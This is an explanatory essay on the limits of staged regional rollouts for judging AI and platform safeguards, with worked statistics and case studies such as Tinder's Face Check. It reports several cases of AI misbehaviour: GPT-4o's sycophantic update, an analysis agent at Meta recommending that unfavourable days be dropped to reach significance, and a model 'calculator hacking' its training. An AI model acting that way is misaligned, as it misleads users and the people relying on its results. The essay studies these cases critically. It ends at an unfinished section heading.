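# What staged regional rollouts can and cannot reveal about whether AI safeguards work

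## What a staged regional rollout is and which questions it can be asked

A safeguard is a feature meant to reduce harm from an AI system or an online platform. Examples include age checks, classifiers that block certain content, and notices that alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in crisis. Chatbots have safeguards, as do older kinds of service such as the gaming platform Roblox, which checks its users' ages, and the dating app Tinder, which has a face scan named Face Check. Companies often launch a safeguard in some countries, states or languages before others, and this is called a staged regional rollout. Launched regions are the places that already have the safeguard, and waiting regions are those that do not have it yet.

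A staged rollout lets people compare teenagers in regions where the safeguard has launched with teenagers in regions still waiting for it. Whether less harm in the launched regions can be credited to the safeguard depends on how and why the company staged the launch, and on what people mean by a safeguard that "works". A company with good early numbers has an obvious reason to cite them.

### Three ways to stage a launch

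A company can stage a launch by share of users, switching the feature on for some accounts and adding more over days or weeks. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began to release on 18 August 2026, is roughly of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the company's chatbot with stricter content limits, break reminders and study tools. Accounts enter it automatically if the user gives an age between 13 and 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026), the release began worldwide and OpenAI expected it to take about two weeks. During that time, two classmates could have had different versions of ChatGPT. The early and late accounts in such a rollout are comparable if the company chooses the order at random, but not if it favours, for example, the most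 active users.

OpenAI staged the rollout of an earlier safeguard, age prediction, by region. The software estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the launch on 20 January and promised it to the EU "in the coming weeks". In April, OpenAI staff told European online-safety centres that one part of the system, which puts accounts of uncertain age into teen settings, was still not available in the EU, according to the minutes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). In May, at least fourteen weeks after the January announcement, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still described age prediction as coming to the EU "soon".

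The feature seems to have launched in Europe since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* listed no European exception. It also said that users in Italy who had verified their age could be exempted from age prediction, which makes sense only if the system runs there. The page gives no date for the European launch, so an outside researcher cannot tell which months came before it and which came after.

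Australia's place in the schedule for ChatGPT for Teens is also unclear. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as OpenAI's expected date for full availability there, three weeks after the global start. But Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens with safety in Australia*, reported on 19 August that OpenAI had already launched it there. The reports can both be right if some Australian accounts got the teen version in August and the rest got it later. In that case, Australia was neither a launched region nor a waiting one for three weeks. OpenAI's launch post gives no dates by country. By December, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* described the version as available to eligible teen accounts and named no regional exception.

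Meta, the owner of Instagram, planned to launch parental controls for AI chats in stages, by language, country and app. The controls, which it previewed on 17 October 2025, would let parents turn off a teenager's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics come up. Lacsina reported in *Meta previews AI-powered parental controls for teens in AI chats* that Meta would start early in 2026 with English-speaking Instagram users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and would add other markets and languages over time. A family in Texas that uses Instagram in Spanish would presumably get the controls later than its English-speaking neighbours.

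A region waiting for a new safeguard usually has some protection already. Before age prediction existed, OpenAI applied extra content limits to accounts whose users gave an age under 18 at sign-up. In early 2026, Europe lacked a way to catch teenagers who had given a false age or none. Comparing Europe with the United States in those months could therefore show only what age prediction adds to the older protections, and only through the accounts that the software moves from one version to the other.

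### Why companies stage launches

Law is the reason companies give most plainly for staging rollouts by region. OpenAI said it delayed age prediction in Europe "to account for regional requirements". Even after launch, the feature differs between countries. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a teenager can correct the error through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, but the identity documents Persona accepts vary by country, and in Italy it may require both a live selfie and a government ID. Lacsina noted that Meta would likewise have to fit its parental controls to each country's privacy law.

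Translation and staffing are less visible constraints, but they probably limit a rollout just as much. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that OpenAI aims to send the notice within an hour of the prompt. To do the same in a new language, the company needs a classifier that recognises distress in that language and reviewers who can read it at any hour. It also needs a suitable helpline for the teenager. OpenAI relies on an outside service, Throughline, to pick one, and such a service has little choice in a country with few helplines.

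Companies also stage rollouts out of caution, because a fault that reaches four countries does less damage than one that reaches them all. A related motive is learning, which is the closest companies come to naming evidence as a purpose. OpenAI wrote that deploying age prediction "helps us learn which signals improve accuracy" and that it would track the rollout closely. It was describing how it would learn to guess ages more accurately, and it did not present the delay in Europe as a way to find out whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

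OpenAI knows how to run experiments. Jonas said it had put Study Mode, the part of ChatGPT that guides students through a problem step by step, through "a number of randomized controlled trials" with positive results, though she declined to give figures. OpenAI also told the European safety centres about a study with the University of Tartu in Estonia of how AI affects learning over time, involving more than 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. For ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI has promised to "measure and publish what we are learning", but has not tied that promise to the order in which accounts or countries received it. An order that lawyers, translators and support managers set for good practical reasons is poorly suited to research, because the factors that move a country up the queue (its language, laws and supply of helplines) may also affect how much harm its teenagers suffer.

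### Four questions of rising difficulty

Asking whether a safeguard "works" can mean asking whether the feature runs, whether people use it, whether it blocks what it should, or whether harm falls. Each question is harder to answer than the one before, and even a good answer to one does not settle those after it.

A tester can find out whether a feature runs with a few accounts and some time. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, ran such tests on ChatGPT for Teens and published its verdict, "unacceptable risk", on 7 October 2026. According to Le Recul's *ChatGPT et les ados* (2026), the testers talked for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on accounts linked to parents' accounts, and no alert went out. Adult accounts that declared an age of 13 never moved to the teen version. These findings don't require comparison with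 a region still waiting for the feature, because a feature that should have acted and did not has failed in any region. But they don't show why it failed. The alert system may have been out of order on those accounts, or it may have been running and rated the conversations as less serious than the testers did, and the two faults need different fixes.

Take-up depends on how much people must do to use the safeguard. ChatGPT for Teens requires no action, because OpenAI switches it on by default. Parental alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and Meta's controls have no effect until a parent uses them. Lacsina noted that few parents had used or understood Meta's earlier parental tools. OpenAI reported "good engagement from families" to the safety centres in April, but the minutes contain no figure. The share of all teen accounts in a region that have a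 linked parent would be a useful measure, since a count of linked accounts rises whenever ChatGPT gains users.

Low take-up also limits how much a feature can reduce harm across a region. Suppose 5% of a region's teenagers have a linked parent, these teenagers are at average risk, and alerts prevent one in five harmful episodes among them. Harm in the whole region then falls by 1%. A change that small can easily be hidden by ordinary month-to-month variation, even though the alerts helped the families that used them a great deal.

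Age prediction can err by missing a teenager or by putting an adult in the teen version, as happened to the users in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. In an invented example, a company has a million accounts, a tenth of which belong to minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The software places 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults in the teen version, so a third of the accounts there belong to adults, and it leaves 10,000 teenagers in the adult version. If the company announced that it had newly protected 135,000 accounts, the count would be correct but would not show how many adults were wrongly included or how many teenagers were missed.

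Misplaced adults are also easier to detect than missed teenagers, because they complain and the appeals process records them. Missed teenagers mostly have no reason to come forward, and some have lied about their age. Complaints from an early rollout are therefore much better evidence of false alarms than of misses. To count the misses, someone has to test the software on people whose real ages are known from another source. Even when the software places a teenager correctly, the chatbot must still respond properly. OpenAI has begun to publish test results on that step, covering difficult cases in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders. If the software places 90% of teenagers correctly and the chatbot handles 95% of their risky requests as it should, about 86% of all teenagers' risky requests get the intended treatment, assuming that missed teenagers get none of it and make risky requests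 at the same rate.

Harm is the hardest of the four to measure because blocking an answer does not necessarily prevent an injury. A teenager may get the refused answer from another chatbot, or may get it from ChatGPT and come to no harm. The most serious outcomes are rare and happen offline, so a company's logs do not record them. OpenAI announced its plan to identify teenage users after a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old, and counting blocked messages cannot show whether such deaths are prevented. Even with perfect measurements, a logical problem would remain.

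### The counterfactual and the average effect

Someone who claims that a safeguard reduced harm is comparing what happened in the launched region with what would have happened there over the same period without the safeguard. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so every method of judging a rollout is a way of estimating it.

A little notation keeps the claim exact. Let Y be an outcome for one teenager: Y is 1 if the teenager has a harmful episode in the six months after the launch date, and 0 otherwise. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the teenager's region has the safeguard, and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. Both refer to the same person in the same six months, so only one of them ever comes about. The letter E stands for the average over a population. The average effect of the safeguard is then

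E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

A value of −0.002 means the safeguard prevents two harmful episodes per thousand teenagers over the half-year, and a positive value means it causes harmful episodes. The 1 in Y(1) means the safeguard has launched in the teenager's region, whether or not it covers that teenager's account, so low take-up pulls the average towards zero. The notation also assumes that one teenager's outcome does not depend on whether others have the safeguard, which is doubtful because teenagers talk to each other.

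Suppose 12 in every thousand teenagers had a harmful episode in the six months before a safeguard launched, and 9 in the six months after. If the number would have fallen to 10 anyway, the safeguard accounts for a drop of only one per thousand. Confounders account for the other two. A confounder is something other than the safeguard that differs between the groups or periods compared and also affects the outcome.

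On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under tougher obligations in the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). OpenAI expected to complete the release of ChatGPT for Teens at about the same time, and schools were reopening. If harm among European teenagers fell that autumn, a simple before-and-after count could not show how much of the fall was due to the teen version, the new legal duties or the school calendar.

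Comparing launched with waiting regions runs into the same trouble in another form. Let D be 1 for people in launched regions and 0 for people in waiting ones, and read the upright bar as "among those with". Then

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The left side is the gap visible in the data. On the right, the first term is the safeguard's effect in the launched regions, and the bracket is the gap that would have existed with no safeguard anywhere. In the example, suppose the launched regions end at 9 per thousand and the waiting regions at 11, so the visible gap is −2. The launched regions would have been at 10 without the safeguard, so its effect is −1. The other −1 comes from differences between the regions that existed from the start.

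A safeguard's effect in the regions where it has launched may differ from its average effect over all regions, which is a weighted mean of the effect in the launched regions and the effect it would have in the regions still waiting. If 40% of teenagers live in launched regions, where the effect is −1 per thousand, and the effect in the waiting regions would be only −0.25, perhaps because the classifier is less accurate in their languages, then the average effect is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.25), or −0.55 per thousand. This is little more than half the effect in the launched regions. More data from the launched regions would make the estimate there more precise but could not, by itself, reveal the effect in the waiting regions.

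## What staged software releases catch and what they miss

Companies that launch a safeguard in stages can use software engineers' tools for staged releases. Engineers built those tools to find faults quickly, not to measure harm.

### From the canary to full release

Engineers call the first small group to get a new version of software the canary. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the streaming company Netflix uses one. Netflix randomly picks one group of users to get the new version of its app and another to stay on the old version. Both groups use the app at the same time, so a difference between them must come from the new version or from luck. When a country gets a feature first, there is no randomly chosen group to compare it with.

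Engineers then watch a set of metrics. One metric at Netflix is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. In one canary, the new version lengthened this delay, and the test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the drop in successful starts triggered an alarm in 11 seconds. Netflix's older method would have needed half an hour or more. The newer test can be this fast because people press play constantly and the app logs each attempt immediately.

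The average can be misleading even for such a simple metric. If a new version makes most videos start slightly sooner and a few start very late, the average delay may not change. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of delays in the two groups. Averages would be misleading in the same way for a chatbot update that badly harms a few users and leaves most unaffected.

If the canary raises no alarm, engineers expand the release, and they need a rule for how far and how fast. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, set out the rule they developed at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. A feature there can go to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users. Before each step, an algorithm estimates the risk of going on:

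R = |δ| × r × q.

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among the users the feature touches, r is the share of users it touches, and q is the share of traffic that would get the feature at the next step. Suppose a feature lowers a metric by 4% among the 10% of users it touches. At 25% of traffic the risk is 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.1%, and at 50% it is 0.2%. If the company tolerates a risk of 0.15%, the feature can go to 25% of traffic but not to 50%. LinkedIn also sets a minimum for r and q, because without one a feature that seriously harmed very few users would always be rated low risk. Crisis notices, which few users see, would need that minimum.

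Every day the algorithm recommends expanding, stopping or waiting for more data. LinkedIn set it to accept up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature that is too risky, and only a 1% chance of stopping a safe one. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the feature expands. Xu and colleagues were comfortable with these settings because LinkedIn had other ways to spot bad experiments quickly. The same settings would be far too lenient for a safeguard whose failures take months to detect.

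The 50% stage, by contrast, is for measuring what the feature does. With total traffic fixed, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users who get the feature, so the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide at 5% as at 50%. LinkedIn keeps a feature at 50% for at least a week because a single day's data over-represent heavy users. Xu and colleagues write that the earlier steps are "not for decision-making". A company that cites good numbers from the first 5% of users is therefore relying on data that LinkedIn's engineers would not use to judge a feature.

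At any stage engineers can roll the release back, returning everyone to the old version. When they go ahead to full release, they sometimes keep a small group, perhaps 5% of users, on the old version for a month or more to see whether an effect lasts once the novelty has worn off. Xu and colleagues say most experiments don't need this held-back group.

### The chance of seeing a rare fault

A canary can only reveal a fault that occurs while the canary is running. If a fault occurs with probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

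1 − (1 − p)^n.

A fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000 uses. In a canary release with 1% of that traffic, or 3,000 uses, the chance is about 3%. The fault would almost certainly be missed in the first stage and appear later, when many more people have the new version.

Language models complicate the formula because some requests are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single p with a separate probability for each request, so the chance of at least one bad answer becomes 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. Much of the risk comes from a few requests with high probabilities, and a small beta test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities for a small set of requests and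 extrapolated from the largest ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the single riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to expand a release.

Often a canary ends with no sign of the fault. The "rule of three" then gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives it for small medical trials by setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no events in n patients, equal to 5% and solving for p. The answer is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If 300,000 uses pass without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 faults over 100 million uses.

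Drug makers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. This matters for a product used in many languages. If only 1% of the 300,000 uses were in Polish, the clean result rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 for Polish speakers, a limit 100 times weaker than the one for all users.

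The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" claim to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a company's monitoring detects only one in five harmful answers, the chance of catching the 1-in-100,000 fault in 300,000 uses drops from 95% to about 45%, and a clean result rules out only rates above 1 in 20,000. Repeated use by the same people weakens the evidence further. If a fault affects only users with a particular condition, a thousand conversations with one healthy user provide almost no evidence about it.

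### Repeated looks and convenient days

Engineers want to check a canary often so that they can stop a bad release early, but the usual statistical tests are designed to be run only once. At the common 5% threshold, a single test raises a false alarm for one harmless version in twenty. Across twenty tests on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Daily checks of one growing dataset reuse earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises with each check.

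Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the old and new versions were identical, and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave false positives in 64 and 57 of the canaries. A sequential test, which requires stronger evidence to allow for the repeated looks, gave none. Similarly, a company that uses a standard test every morning to check whether harm has fallen will eventually see an apparent fall, even if harm hasn't changed.

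There are several ways to correct the threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) derives p-values that remain valid whenever someone chooses to look or stop. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a fixed end date and a planned series of looks. From day five, the team compares the result each day with two boundaries, launching the feature if the result is above the upper one and abandoning it if the result is below the lower one. The boundaries start far apart, because early data are noisy, and meet on the last day at the threshold Meta would have used anyway. Perini and colleagues applied this rule to about 2,000 of Meta's online tests. The average length fell from 14 days to about 8, and the false-alarm rate stayed near its 10% target.

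The correction works only if people follow it. Perini and colleagues point out that a team that continues after crossing the lower boundary gives itself extra chances to cross the upper one by luck. Early stopping also exaggerates effect sizes. If a test stops on day five only when the measured improvement exceeds 6%, every test that stops for success that day will report more than 6%, even if the true improvement is 2%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. When a company expands a rollout because an early figure was good, this is a reason to discount that figure.

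AI agents have made this kind of error easier to commit. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's employees use to fetch and check the results of A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing data from days that looked bad for the experiment. Some employees asked for this kind of help outright. One asked whether any seven-day period gave a statistically significant result. Another named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

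Meta had restricted the agent to choosing which procedures to run, while ordinary, predictable code calculated every number. Each figure could therefore be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because the fault lay in the choice of days. Before such agents existed, searching through dozens of time windows took an analyst hours, which limited how much people searched. Meta now audits finished sessions for signs of such searching, and Daley and colleagues advise basing launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment begins. A company that wants outsiders to trust its rollout results could publish those choices before the launch, which would take very little effort.

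### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Corrected thresholds do not help when the metrics fail to measure the problem. The best-documented example in AI is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

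Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results "generally looked good". It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that these users were also more likely to return to the chatbot each day. The one discouraging sign came from the expert testers who talk with each new model, some of whom told OpenAI that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process contained no test for it, although employees had discussed the risk for some time.

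OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few experts' unease, and it relied on the metrics. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

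A larger or longer A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and it believes this made the model more agreeable. The test therefore measured much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault, and adding users would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked being flattered.

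Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said the same of "the last couple of" updates. An A/B test compares a new version with the old one, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share equally.

Once OpenAI had a metric for sycophancy, the same method worked much better. For GPT-5, released that August, the company scored a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. These figures measure the model's replies, not their effects on users. OpenAI added that emotional dependency and distress are hard to measure, partly because they seem to be rare.

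A company still has to find the faults it hasn't thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this before any user gets the new model. The researchers have the new model write the next reply in recent real conversations, then search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Applied to GPT-5.1 in hindsight, the search would have found "calculator hacking", a new way the model gamed its training. But the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of it per 100,000 replies in a later model, GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 35.2. Most of the gap seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live product. A staged release is therefore still necessary after careful simulation, and it would have caught this increase only because OpenAI was by then counting cases of calculator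 hacking.

Releasing several changes at once can also hide a fault that users have already noticed. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code, its programming agent. Code reviews and automated tests missed a bug in one of them that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic has since promised broader tests and more gradual rollouts. The broader tests may matter more, since one that was run after the complaints revealed a 3% drop that the original tests had missed.

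### Safe to expand and still unproven

A safeguard that does nothing would pass most staged releases. If a bug kept a crisis alert from ever going out, the alert would cause no crashes or delays, no parent would complain about a false alarm, and teenagers would use the chatbot as much as before. Every metric would stay within its limits, and the company would expand the alert to the next group of countries. Only a metric that compared alerts with known crises would reveal the bug. The company would have to create that metric deliberately, as Common Sense Media's testers in effect did with their staged conversations.

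A safeguard that works may look like a fault. LinkedIn's risk formula uses the size of a change in a metric and ignores its direction, because a rise can turn out to be bad. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, their algorithm stopped 29% of them before they reached half of all users. The researchers suspected that many of the stopped experiments were meant to move the metrics. Break reminders that persuade teenagers to log off would shorten their sessions, so a company that monitors session length might hold the reminders back.

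Companies also decide whether to expand a release too early to know whether harm has fallen. In the LinkedIn replay, features that reached 50% of users took a median of 12 days to get there, and the rules then called for one more week before full release. A fall in self-harm among teenagers could take many months to show in hospital records, and detecting it would require an experiment designed to measure that effect. On LinkedIn's schedule, everyone would have the safeguard after about three weeks, leaving no comparison group unless the company had withheld the safeguard from some users.

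## How the choice of launch regions distorts before-and-after results

A regional rollout can leave waiting regions without a safeguard for months, which may be long enough to see whether harm changes. Companies often ignore those regions, though, and report only how far a number fell in the launched regions after the launch. The ratio of harm after the launch (A) to harm before it (B) is the product of the safeguard's own effect (e) and the change that would have occurred anyway (d):

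A / B = e × d.

Suppose harm halves after a launch but would have fallen by 30% anyway. Harm is then at 50% of its original level instead of 70%, and 50/70 is about 0.71, so the safeguard cut harm by about 29% rather than 50%. A before-and-after figure is accurate only if harm would have stayed about the same without the safeguard, and companies often have reasons to launch first in places where harm would have changed anyway.

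### Why some regions come first

Governments that threaten a company tend to get its safeguards early. *WhatsApp Has a New Plan for Fighting Its Lethal Fake News Problem* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the messaging service announced a strict limit on forwarding for India on the same day that the Indian government warned it might sue. A government worried enough to sue will usually act in other ways too, for example through the police or rules for rival services. If harm then falls, the company can easily credit its own feature with all the improvement. Launching after a scandal creates a similar problem, because a region that has just had an exceptionally bad month will probably have a better one next, even without the safeguard.

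Launching in a small market limits the damage if the feature is faulty, but there are so few incidents that the count varies a lot by chance. Counts are steadier in a large market, but the company may assign more moderators and engineers to it than to later markets. Yoel Roth, head of trust and safety at Tinder's parent company Match Group, said Tinder extended Face Check to California because of the state's size, demographics and strong online safety and privacy laws, according to Axios' *Tinder to require Face Check for new users in California*.

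Companies often launch safeguards first in countries where many people speak English, as Roblox did when it began its age checks in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Classifiers also tend to be most accurate in English, so the measured effect may be correct but larger than other countries will see. Starting where compliance is easiest can also produce results that overstate the effect elsewhere. Match Group plans to launch Face Check "in markets where local regulations permit", so places with strict rules on face scans will get it last. If regulators there are also tougher on fraud, the scan will have less fraud left to prevent.

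Early results can also decide which regions come next. Roth told Axios that results from Colombia and Canada were promising, and that Tinder would watch users' reactions in California before deciding whether to go further. This is sensible, but the public then hears mostly about features that did well in their first markets. Some of those did well partly by luck, so their early results tend to overstate their effect, just as winning A/B tests do (the "winner's curse").

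### What else changes around a launch

A company in trouble usually takes several measures at once. In the month that WhatsApp limited forwarding in India, it began labelling forwarded messages, removed a quick-forward button there and bought full-page newspaper advertisements about false information. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effects of these measures. New laws create the same problem. In October 2026, the United States began requiring dating apps to tell users when someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud (Shiel, 2026, *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*). Any study of American dating apps that spans that month will have to account for the new requirement.

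With AI products, the company may also replace the model underneath the safeguard. If OpenAI had launched a crisis notice in Canada the same week it released GPT-5, which was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the new model alone could have caused any drop in conversations that fed a user's distress.

Seasonal effects are easier to correct for. A safeguard against bullying among classmates will seem to work if it launches just before the summer holidays and seem to fail if it launches just after them. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of this error but adds the effects of everything else that changed over the year.

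News coverage affects reports of harm more than harm itself. If a television programme about romance scams airs in launch week, more users will recognise scammers and report them, and the safeguard may look useless or even harmful. Once viewers forget the programme, reports will fall, and a company that uses launch week as its baseline will see an apparent improvement.

The mix of users can also change, sometimes because of the safeguard itself. Suppose newcomers make up a fifth of a dating app's users and file 10 scam reports per thousand each month, while established users file 2 per thousand. The overall rate is 3.6 per thousand. If a compulsory face scan drives away half of the honest newcomers, the overall rate falls by a fifth, to about 2.9, even though the remaining users are no safer.

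Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Take twelve similar regions that each average 10 incidents a month, with only chance making one month differ from another. In a typical month the worst of the twelve will have about 15. If the company launches its safeguard there, the expected count for the next month is 10, so a feature that does nothing will appear to have cut incidents by a third. When bad months tend to persist, the drop is smaller. The expected next count is then

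μ + ρ(x − μ),

where μ is the region's usual level, x is the latest count and ρ is the correlation between one month and the next. With μ at 10, x at 15 and ρ at 0.6, the region should expect 13 incidents. Some crises do grow, of course, as when one attack inspires others. In that case d is above 1, and a before-and-after figure makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

### Tinder's Face Check

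Tinder's Face Check requires new users to record a short video selfie. Software checks that the person is live, that their face matches the profile photos and that the same face does not appear on other accounts. The feature had been live in Colombia and Canada for six months when Match Group discussed its second-quarter 2025 results, according to Investment Wiki's *Match Group:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*. It launched in California in mid-2025. That October, Match Group announced in *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) that the check was required for new users in seven countries and California, and that more American states would follow.

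Match Group also reported that, in early results, exposure to potential bad actors had fallen by over 60% and reports of bad actors by over 40%. It attributed these falls to Face Check "when coupled with other recent safety initiatives". Those initiatives included upgrades to Tinder's bot detection, which the company's second-quarter release, *Tinder Transformation Advances, Hinge Grows Revenue 25% Year-Over-Year*, described alongside the expansion of Face Check.

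Later accounts omitted this qualification. Smalley's *Tinder to expand face verification tech to more states* attributed the 60% to Face Check alone. Match Group repeated both figures in its November results without mentioning other initiatives. By February, Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) stated that Face Check "has led to" a reduction of more than 50% in interactions with bad actors.

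In a footnote to the October figures, Match Group says it used "a random weighted sample of in-app profile views". It defines bad actors as accounts that behave deceptively or harmfully, including spammers, scammers and bots. Random sampling is a sound way to estimate exposure, though the company was counting profile views, not people who lost money. The footnote leaves out the sample size, the weights, and how the company decided which profiles belonged to bad actors.

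The last omission matters because Tinder's scam-detection models may have been out of date. *Casi 1,5 millones de estafadores hicieron match en las app de citas* (Bahamonde, 2026) reports that a congressional committee later found an internal document from August 2025 saying that Tinder had not retrained several of these models on recent data and that their performance had suffered. A company official called the claim that some models had gone years without an update "false and misleading". If ageing software, rather than trained reviewers, labelled the sample, exposure would appear to fall whenever the software missed more scammers.

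The broad definition of a bad actor could also hide differences between kinds of bad actors. Suppose bots account for 80% of all views of bad actors, and Face Check eliminates three-quarters of the bot views but none of the views of scammers who are real people using their own faces. Total exposure to bad actors would fall by 60%, but exposure to the human scammers would not change. Greig (2026) reported in *Congressional probe faults Match Group* that the committee's investigators objected to Match Group's habit of combining scammers with spam.

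If the two October figures, a 60% fall in exposure and a 40% fall in reports, cover the same places and the same period, then reports per exposure rose by half, which is a little odd. The accounts that remained may have been more alarming than the ones that vanished, or users may have become quicker to report.

To judge Face Check's own effect, an outsider would need several more facts:

- **The baseline.** A fall from 10% of profile views to 4% and a fall from 0.5% to 0.2% are both falls of 60%, but the first spares users far more encounters with bad actors. The period matters as well, since a baseline taken during a wave of scams would exaggerate the improvement.
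- **A comparison group**, such as exposure in countries still waiting for Face Check over the same months.
- **Dates**, both for the launch in each market and for each of the "other recent safety initiatives".
- **Results by country.** In a pooled figure, one very large market such as India could outweigh all the others.
- **Uncertainty.** If the company found 50 bad profiles in a sample before launch and 20 in an equally large sample afterwards, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 76%. With 5,000 and 2,000, the range would be 58% to 62%.

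Match Group now reports a reduction of roughly 60% in every market since the checks began, according to Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026), a reprint of an NBC News story. Similar falls in very different countries make it unlikely that a local event, such as a police raid in Colombia, explains them. Changes that Tinder made everywhere could still explain them. The company deployed new detection models from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and in 2026 it also added 169 automated rules against fake accounts and improved 108 others.

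Match Group told the committee that pilots on Tinder in the United States cut interactions with scam accounts by 70%. Match Group's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* reports a reduction of only 20–30% on Hinge, another of the company's dating apps. Hinge may have had fewer bots to remove. Improved detection may also have caused part of the reduction on Tinder, in which case Hinge's figure would be the better estimate of what a face scan does by itself.

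The true effect could also be larger than the company claims. The committee found that profile views for the median scammer on Tinder rose by more than 700% between May 2024 and December 2025, which Bahamonde describes as a worldwide figure. Total exposure also depends on the number of scammers, so it need not have risen as much, but it may have been rising in places without Face Check. A fall of 60% means that A/B is 0.4. If exposure would otherwise have doubled, e is 0.2 and the scan cut exposure by 80%. If the other initiatives would have cut exposure by 30% without the scan, e is 0.57 and the scan cut the remaining exposure by 43%. Face Check very probably does keep many fake accounts away from users, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it cut exposure by closer to 40% or 80%.

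### WhatsApp's forwarding limit

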